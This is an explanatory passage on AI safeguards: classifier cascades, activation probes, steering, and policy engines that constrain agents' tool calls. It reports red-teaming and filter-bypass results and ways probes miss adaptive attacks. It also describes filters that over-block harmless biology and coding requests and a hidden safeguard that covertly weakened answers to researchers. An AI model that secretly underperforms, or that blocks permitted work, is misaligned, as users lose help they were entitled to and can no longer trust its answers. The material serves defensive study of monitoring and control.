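If the cheap filter costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap one passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

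*c*₁ + *ec*₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage filter used about a third as much compute as the second-stage filter and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute that the second-stage filter would use alone, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Compared with the exchange filter, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. Much of that reduction came from newer models and better software, since the updated second-stage filter by itself already used a third as much compute as the exchange filter.

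The saving has a cost in missed harm. If the first filter misses a share *m*₁ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share *m*₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

In a cascade, the second filter checks only what the first one flags. If the first filter misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of the attacks it checks, the cascade misses 6.9% in total. Even a perfect second filter can't catch attacks that the first one let pass, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first filter's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

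Their final system uses a probe as the first stage. The probe works on activations that the model has computed anyway, so it costs almost nothing. It passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and the system then combined the two scores:

*z* = 0.55*z*₁ + 0.45*z*₂,

where *z*₁ is the probe's score and *z*₂ the filter's, both as log-odds. If the probe gives 2 and the filter gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a confident filter can overrule a mildly suspicious probe. Combining the two works better than combining two text filters, because the probe and the text filter tend to make different mistakes.

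Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows. Compute use is relative to the older pair of filters, which they rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
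| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange filter. If the older pair still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the final system would add less than 1%. This estimate is approximate because the rebuilt pair differs from the 2025 pair.

The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but the rebuilt pair refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that drop. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

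Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that breaking the system takes effort, but it doesn't show that breaking it is impossible. Participants in the reward programme also found no such method against the earlier cascade, but experts working outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

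### Why most flags are wrong

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of a filter's flags can be false alarms, even if it flags few harmless exchanges. Suppose a filter checks one million exchanges, of which ten are harmful, and catches nine of the ten. If it also flags 0.05% of the other 999,990, it raises about 500 false alarms. Only 9 of about 509 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

The cause is the same as with the bank's fraud filter, but harm is 50 times rarer here. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall more than 50-fold, to nine in a million. The figure of ten is invented, and the true figure is hard to measure because harmful exchanges that get past the filter aren't flagged.

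The false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. If all 500 fell among 10,000 exchanges about chemistry and biology, the filter would wrongly block 5% of those exchanges.

### What happens after a flag

A host can refuse a flagged request, give it to a less capable model, keep a record for later analysis, or have a person review it. Human review is slow when most flags are wrong. Reviewing the 509 flags at two minutes each would take 17 hours and turn up nine harmful exchanges.

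Anthropic chose a mixture of these for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but had stricter filters. Anthropic said at the launch that the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user was told.

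Because the user still gets an answer, a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would, and the host can set a lower threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would catch harmless requests and put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many exchanges and the Fable filters cover far more subjects.

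Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that some over-blocking is intentional. The filters block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Amazon researchers reported a way around the filters, and on 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

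### What the customer sees

Programs that use Claude receive a refusal as an ordinary successful response with a special stop reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, lists five named categories:

- cyber harm
- biological harm
- help with developing competing AI models
- attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning
- other violations of the usage policy

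A program that checks only for error messages will miss refusals, because the request has technically succeeded. A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial answer.

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to another model is automatic unless the user turns it off. Companies that build on the models have to set up the switch themselves, and can either let Anthropic choose the replacement based on the category or list up to three models to use. Requests for the model's internal reasoning have no recommended replacement, so they remain refused.

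If the switch comes partway through an answer the user is already reading, the second model continues from the text so far. Later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the second model for about an hour, which avoids paying for an attempt the filter would probably stop again.

False alarms can cost customers money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the filters refused before any output. It now charges for them in three categories (biological harm, competing AI models and internal reasoning) to discourage people from testing the filters at scale. It says these are the categories with few false positives. A customer whose harmless request is refused in one of them pays for both the refused request and the replacement model's answer.

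A filter may flag something the customer didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters also check files, search results and stored memories that the model reads. At a company like the imaginary bank, a stranger's document could therefore interrupt a customer's conversation.

Anthropic also required 30-day storage of all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models. The stored records can help detect attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that scores one exchange at a time may miss. They can also show which flags were wrong. Business customers raised concerns about the storage, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an alternative in which companies keep the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves.

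### The safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards applied to requests about developing frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that it would make the model less effective on these requests, and that users would not see this happen. Anthropic would do this by changing the prompt or adjusting the model itself, rather than by switching to another model.

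Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for someone to work out which wording avoids it. But if the filter mistakenly flags a researcher's harmless request, she has no way of knowing, and might take a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. She wouldn't know to complain or ask another model.

AI researchers objected within days. Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, according to a later Fortune report (2026).

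Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the restriction visible but would have preferred the company to drop it. Anthropic has kept the restriction, and help with competing AI models is now one of the five named categories.

### Narrowing the filters

When Fable 5 launched, its filter blocked almost all biology questions. A patient asking about a lab result got the same less capable model as someone asking about a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company fixed part of this in August. The company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the filter.

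In Anthropic's own tests, biology questions caused about 85% fewer switches to another model. The filter now allows everyday health questions and more clinical work, but it still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't say what share it misses. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop came from the filter becoming more accurate rather than more permissive.

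Cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code with Fable 5.1, whose release Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates to 1 September. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, though not build attacks that exploit them. Some requests that the filters correctly flagged under the old rules are therefore now allowed.

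Anthropic also runs verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can get models with fewer restrictions. This makes sense because harmful requests should be even rarer among vetted laboratories than among the public, so nearly every flag would be false, and each would interrupt someone's work. Some risk remains, because a vetted laboratory can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

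Anthropic has kept this arrangement beyond the model it was built for. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most apps, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The company has also added similar filters to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that signals about how much the company trusts an account now help reduce false positives from those filters.

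### Filters for models that a host runs itself

A bank that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't get Anthropic's filters, but it can download a filter too. Meta released the first version of Llama Guard, a language model trained for this purpose, in December 2023. The bank gives it a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and it returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category. The bank can also use the probability Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" as a score and set its own threshold. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, also accepts images.

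OpenAI's open filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, reads the host's written policy each time it runs and reasons about it before giving a verdict. A bank can therefore change its rules without retraining the filter, but the reasoning adds computation to every exchange. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, also open, scores each token as the model writes it, as Anthropic's answer filter does.

Whichever it picks, the bank should measure the error rates on its own traffic. If a filter flags none of *n* harmless exchanges, the bank can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 3/*n*. To establish a rate below 0.05%, it needs 6,000 harmless exchanges, all unflagged, which the imaginary bank collects in under two hours. The miss rate is harder to measure, because the bank sees only 50 fraud attempts a day and first has to identify them. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 60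 harmful examples, all of them caught.

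## Can a model's internal activations be used to detect and stop misuse?

A text filter such as Llama Guard runs a second model on every message. A probe avoids most of that extra computation by using activations that the main model already computes. The bank could attach a probe to an assistant that runs on its own machines. If the assistant runs on another company's servers, only that company has access to the activations.

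### Scoring a token

The simplest probe is linear. At a chosen layer, the model has a list of activations *h*₁, *h*₂, … for each token, usually several thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

The score *z* can be any number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns it into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 5 means 99.3%, and a score of −1 means 27%.

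To train the probe, a developer runs harmful and harmless texts through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the two groups get different scores.

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate filter takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe saves this computation only if the main model is processing the text anyway, because computing the activations requires running that model.

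### Combining the scores

A prompt may have thousands of tokens, but the host needs one decision about the whole prompt. Combining the token scores is called pooling, and the simplest way is to take their mean.

Averaging token scores works badly when a harmful passage is short and the prompt is long. Suppose the passage's 10 tokens each score +5 and the other 100,000 each score −1. The mean is (50 − 100,000)/100,010, or about −0.9994, which is almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful passage.

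One remedy is a moving average, which the software updates after each token:

*a*ₜ = 0.5*z*ₜ + 0.5*a*ₜ₋₁.

The prompt's score is the highest value that *a*ₜ reaches. In the example, it climbs from −1 to 4.99 by the end of the harmful passage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested both methods on requests about biological weapons. The probe that used the mean did worse than the smallest text filter they tried, while the probe that used the moving average did about as well as a filter that takes 2% as much compute to run as the main model.

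Another remedy is to take the maximum of rolling means. The software averages every run of, say, 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, which is +5 here. This method is less sensitive to single tokens than the moving average. If one harmless word scores +5 among neighbours at −1, the moving average rises to +2, but the highest 10-token average is −0.4.

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It computes a second number *g*ₜ for each token from the activations and takes a weighted average of the scores:

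Σₜ e^(*g*ₜ)*z*ₜ / Σₜ e^(*g*ₜ).

This helps less with long prompts. For the 10 harmful tokens to bring the average above zero, each must have more than 2,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. A probe trained on short texts is unlikely to learn such extreme weights.

The best kind of pooling also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds on Llama 3.3 70B, using probes for conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, the plain mean and an average weighted by the scores themselves did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

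At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model tested as a monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block customers on its own. But the probe used roughly a million times less compute than language models of similar overall accuracy, so it could serve as the first stage of a cascade. It also improved noticeably after training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

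### Training on unfinished answers

A probe that monitors an answer while the model writes it has to score unfinished text, but people label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that paragraph.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this for Anthropic's probe by giving some positions more influence on training than others. They first average the scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score *s*ₜ, so that a single stray token cannot trigger an alarm. The training error at position *t* then gets the weight

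e^(*s*ₜ) / Σᵤ e^(*s*ᵤ),

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position with a smoothed score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the shared opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a large weight and a large penalty.

Once the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the software needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

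In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the probe did almost as well as a text filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did best when it used activations from every layer, and about 1.4% of the attacks then succeeded. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text filter did.

### Google's probes for Gemini

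*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of probes built for a commercial model. It describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The harmless examples included ordinary coding and chat traffic, as well as security questions that attackers might also ask, such as requests to check code for vulnerabilities.

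The probes had to work on prompts far longer than the ones they were trained on. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code from public repositories. The long attacks placed a harmful request before, after or within such code. Training on prompts of this length was possible but cost 22 times as much because the activations don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

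Kramár and colleagues rated each check by a weighted average of its error rates. The weights, which reflect how rare attacks are, were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

| Check | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
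|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks, as the dilution example suggests. The moving average caught nearly all of them but raised far too many false alarms. It also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-message security conversations.

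The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. It then takes attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. Google also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their results. The best had an overall error of 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's 2.64% to call either one better.

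In Kramár and colleagues' main results, one variant of the selected probe had an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. They write that this variant outperforms all the language models they tested, but it beat only Flash Lite. The uncertainty is large, so a fair reading is that the probes came close to the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

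A cascade did better than either method alone. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, though the uncertainty is again large. Anthropic's cascade instead sends everything above a single threshold to the second stage, so the probe's score alone is never enough to classify an exchange as harmful.

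The overall error gives so much weight to ordinary traffic that it can be low even for a check that misses many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of the adversarial prompts from automated red-teaming. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe did better than Flash on a set of older, publicly known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

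Google has nevertheless put probes into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well these probes would detect harm partway through an answer.

### What a probe responds to

A probe learns whatever separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones, which may be only vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that counting short word sequences detected malicious prompts about as well as probes did. The probes relied heavily on trigger words and how instructions were phrased, and they failed on data with those cues removed.

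Pooling can make this worse. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) argues that methods based on a few high-scoring tokens put too much weight on isolated technical terms, which causes false alarms for professionals. It proposes training probes to require evidence from several parts of a text. But that should make a short harmful passage in a long prompt harder to catch, so a host may have to decide whether false alarms or missed misuse would be worse.

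A bank might also want a probe to check compliance with a written rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether probes and text filters use the rule. They measured accuracy by how often a violation gets a worse score than a compliant case, so guessing gives 50%. Their own probe, on a small Llama model, reached 95.2% with the correct rule in the text and 95.5% both with no rule and with a rule from an unrelated field. When they kept the rule and removed the description of the case, accuracy fell to 56%.

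These results might only mean that the rule was unnecessary for those cases, so Sadhu and colleagues built a test in which it was essential. Each item combines two rules with two cases. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them longer. A company that kept its records for 400 days breaks the first rule and obeys the second, while one that deleted them after 30 days does the opposite. The correct answer therefore depends on both the rule and the case.

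Random guessing gets all four combinations right 6.25% of the time. Existing probes scored at most 3.5%, and the best probe trained on this test scored 11%. The filters did no better, including one designed to apply any policy it is given. In a separate test, that filter usually cited the right clause, but replacing the clause with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

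A language model got none of the sets of four right when it had to answer immediately, and 74% right when it could reason step by step. The 74% figure comes from only 40 sets and a single prompt, and the reasoning used much more computation, but it shows that the task is solvable. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes a similar distinction using matched harmful and harmless requests. It finds that probes can detect risk but are poor at judging whether the context makes a request acceptable.

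This suggests that the bank could use a probe to detect conversations that sound like fraud and send them to a slower model or a person. A policy engine, not the probe, should decide whether 1,001 dollars exceeds a limit of 1,000, because it can do so exactly.

### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one particular model, so updating the model can make the probe unreliable even if the new model is just as safe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on several open models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantization did little harm, but fine-tuning often made the probes worse, especially those for private information. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests affected probes much more than quantization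 did.

Small numerical differences between machines seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under different batch sizes and levels of precision. On prompts, probes trained under one configuration also worked under another. The bank would therefore need to retest its probes after fine-tuning its assistant, but probably not whenever the number of simultaneous customers changes.

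### Changing the activations

A host with access to activations can also alter them while the model runs, which is called steering. It first needs a direction *v*, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. A common way to get one is to average the activations over examples of a behaviour, average them over examples without it, and subtract. At each token, the software then replaces the activations *h* with

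*h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. The weights in the model's file stay the same, so a hash of that file would not reveal the steering.

A direction in a model's activations that can be used to detect a problem can't necessarily be used to fix it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven small language models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to detect wrong answers. In the four models with more than a billion weights, the probes ranked a wrong answer above a right one 66% to 73% of the time. They then steered each model along the direction for wrong answers, at six strengths and both ways, but this corrected none of the wrong answers.

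The direction may accompany errors without causing them. But Roy and colleagues steered at only one layer and one token position, so a broader intervention might have worked. Steering also cannot recover a fact that the model never learned.

Even for detection, the probability the model assigned to its own answer worked better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million weights. The probe's advantage is that it can give a signal before the model writes its first word. A host could use that signal to have the model look something up before answering, although the early signal was weak, and it was clear in only some of the models.

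Steering has worked better on a model's general manner. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as flattery and used them to monitor and steer models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this to a direction for how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. To find this direction, they had three open models answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as consultants and ghosts, then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the assistant.

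Models can drift away from the assistant role without any attack, for example in long conversations with distressed users. Constant steering would also affect conversations in which nothing is wrong, so Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far. If *v* has length 1, the product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the assistant. Capping sets a minimum τ for it:

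*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

Suppose τ is 2. If the product is 3, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If the product is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the software adds 1.5*v* and raises the product to 2.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and at 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to draw the models into harmful roles. The models did not get worse overall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When Lu and colleagues replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a simulated user to withdraw from other people, the capped model suggested contact with others.

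These figures may be better than capping would achieve on new tests, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on the same tests. They set τ near the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the cap probably also alters many answers that needed no correction. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and none used step-by-step reasoning. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, so capping reduces this kind of misuse but does not enforce a rule against it.

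### Side effects and use in products

Directions for different behaviours overlap, so steering one behaviour can also change another. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, partly because the steering directions overlapped with the one that governs refusals. For example, a bank that steered its assistant to be more agreeable could also make the assistant easier to misuse.

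Developers can predict some of the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used the unsteered model to predict which other behaviours would change and in which direction, though not by how much, which gives developers a list of behaviours to test. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a way to steer a model by a chosen amount while disturbing everything else as little as possible. A fixed set of tests can still miss damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found settings that preserved a model's abilities on the chosen benchmarks but damaged them on others.

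Companies other than the large AI developers also use probes commercially. Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* summarises an interview with staff of the interpretability company Goodfire. It reports that the Japanese company Rakuten uses Goodfire's methods in production to detect personal data in several languages. This is close to what the bank needs for its rule about emails, but the account comes from Goodfire, the supplier, and gives no error rates.

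There is no comparable public evidence that a major AI company routinely enforces its rules by steering, though Fable 5's short-lived hidden safeguard may have used it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that large developers have little use for steering because they can train the behaviour they want into the model directly. Model size does not seem to be the obstacle, since Goodfire's staff steered Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, during the interview.

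## How are an agent's actions kept within set rules?

Steering may make an assistant less likely to attempt a forbidden transfer, but it can't rule one out. To enforce a firm limit, the bank has to use a policy engine outside the model to decide whether each transfer the model proposes goes ahead.

### Proposing and authorizing an action

A model can't move money by itself. It can only produce a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments, such as a payee and an amount, and other software has to carry out the call. A bank can therefore put a policy engine between the model and the payment system. The engine checks the call against its rules, then passes it to the payment system, refuses it or refers it to a person.

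The bank could instead write the limit into the system prompt, but then the model has to apply it correctly every time, even when a fraudster puts an instruction to ignore it in a payment reference. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe an open-source program for running agents that separates proposing an action from authorizing it. They present it as a design and claim no formal guarantee.

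In 1972 the security researcher James Anderson wrote that a program that authorizes other software's actions must check every action, be impossible for that software to alter, and be small enough for people to verify.

The bank breaks the first condition if its assistant has the payment system's password, or a second tool that can move money. Only the policy engine should have the password. Agents that write and run their own programs are harder to control, because one call to run a script can open files and send data over the internet but may show only the script's name.

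A check on tool calls also does not cover the assistant's text, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. If a planted instruction makes the assistant give the customer a fraudster's account number, and she makes the payment herself on the bank's website, the engine has no tool call to check.

To meet the second condition, the bank has to store the rules and running totals where the assistant can't change them. Some systems let the agent do more of its own supervision. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), for example, the agent uses rules written in ordinary language to judge after each step whether it has caused an incident, and then repairs the damage. In tests on three kinds of agent, AIR detected over 90% of incidents and repaired over 95%. This is useful when the agent can undo the damage, for example by deleting a copied file.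 But it may be impossible to get a payment back, and an attacker who has misled the agent may also mislead its judgement of the incident.

The third condition is easy to meet for a transfer limit, which takes a few lines of code, but much harder for a system that has to determine what an arbitrary program does.

### A rule in three parts

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose a small language for such rules. The bank's limit of 1,000 dollars a day per recipient would look like this:

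```
rule @daily_cap
trigger Transfer
check exceeds_daily_cap
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. The check is one or more conditions, all of which must be true. For the response, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it has broken and have it plan again.

The bank's programmers have to write the function "exceeds_daily_cap". AgentSpec controls when it runs and what happens with the result, but if the function adds up the wrong transfers, the rule enforces the wrong limit.

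The choice of response matters too. Stopping the agent would end the whole task. Asking the customer to approve the transfer would be a mistake here, because she could override the bank's limit, perhaps on the instructions of a fraudster on the phone. Having the model plan again would let the assistant suggest a smaller transfer, which would be subject to the same check.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper gives a figure of over 90%, which would match these counts if it excluded two categories where the programs didn't contain the requested fault. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

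Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out 79% of the instructions that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto a list of items that may get wet, prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. Rules also prevented every violation in eight driving scenarios.

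Each check took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so these results apply to dangers that someone has already thought of. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well, flagging 87% of the risky programs and preventing violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of these rules banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for a plant.

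### The daily cap, step by step

Suppose the customer asks the assistant for several transfers to the same recipient on one day.

| Proposed transfer | Already sent today | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 600 | Allow |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | Allow |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | Refuse |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Allow |

The refused 200 dollars don't count towards the total, so the final 100 still fits.

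This calculation can go wrong if two requests arrive together. If the assistant proposes two 600-dollar transfers at once, the engine may look up the total for both before it records either, so it approves both and 1,200 dollars go out. The engine therefore has to check and update the total in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

The engine should add the amount to the total before it sends the payment and subtract it if the payment system reports a failure. If no reply comes, the amount should stay in the total, because the payment may have gone through. The engine should also identify recipients by account number, since a name may have several spellings. If the cap is meant to include payments the customer makes on the website, the total has to come from the bank's ledger, not the engine's own record.

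The bank also has to decide what happens when the check fails to run. The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues allow a call if the gate's program crashes, so that a programming error can't block useful work. For a transfer limit, the engine should refuse the transfer instead, because otherwise the limit wouldn't be enforced whenever the ledger is unavailable.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

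To enforce the cap, the engine needs to store one number per recipient per day. A rule about where data may go requires a different kind of memory, because an action that is harmless at one moment can leak data at the next.

The *Tether* paper, from Google DeepMind and university researchers, describes an agent that may read a company's inventory but not send it to an outside website. The agent uploads a harmless report to such a site, copies the inventory into the report, and uploads it again. Only the second upload breaks the rule, but the two upload commands are identical, so an engine that checks each command separately has to allow both or refuse both.

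Tether gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive". When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report's label changes to "sensitive". A rule that only public files may leave the machine then blocks the second upload. The label follows the data through any number of copies, so the upload is blocked even if the agent first saves the inventory in a temporary file.

The agent also has a label. Once the agent has read a sensitive file, Tether treats whatever it writes afterwards as potentially sensitive. The bank could enforce its rule about personal data this way, by blocking emails to outside addresses once the assistant has opened a customer's record. Like Schneider's ban on sending after reading, this would stop some harmless messages.

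### Sandboxes and network rules

To update the labels, Tether has to know what each command does, which may not be clear from the command's text. It therefore runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't change the rest of the machine. The command works on a disposable layer over the real files. Tether records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or contact another computer.

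Tether copies a command's file changes from the sandbox to the real system only if the rules permit what the command did, and otherwise discards them. Network traffic needs separate treatment, because deleting the sandbox doesn't bring back data that has already left. Tether therefore sends all outgoing requests through a proxy, a program that holds each request until the policy engine has checked it and forwards it if the engine approves.

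System calls show which files a program opened, but not what it did with the contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them. This cautious rule causes false alarms. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files, and Tether then blocks later steps even if the agent never used the contents of those files.

*Tether* reports a test on recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks. For comparison, it also reports results for Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews commands before they run.

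| Check | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether's perfect score covers 344 attacks, all of a kind that it can trace. They exclude attacks that used background processes or databases, for example. Tether can block such processes and databases outright, but it can't follow data through them. Other attacks, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent is allowed to edit, break no rule about data. According to *Tether*, 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other need a check based on the meaning of the content. Tether's developers used runs from these collections to improve the policy, so new tasks might produce more false alarms.

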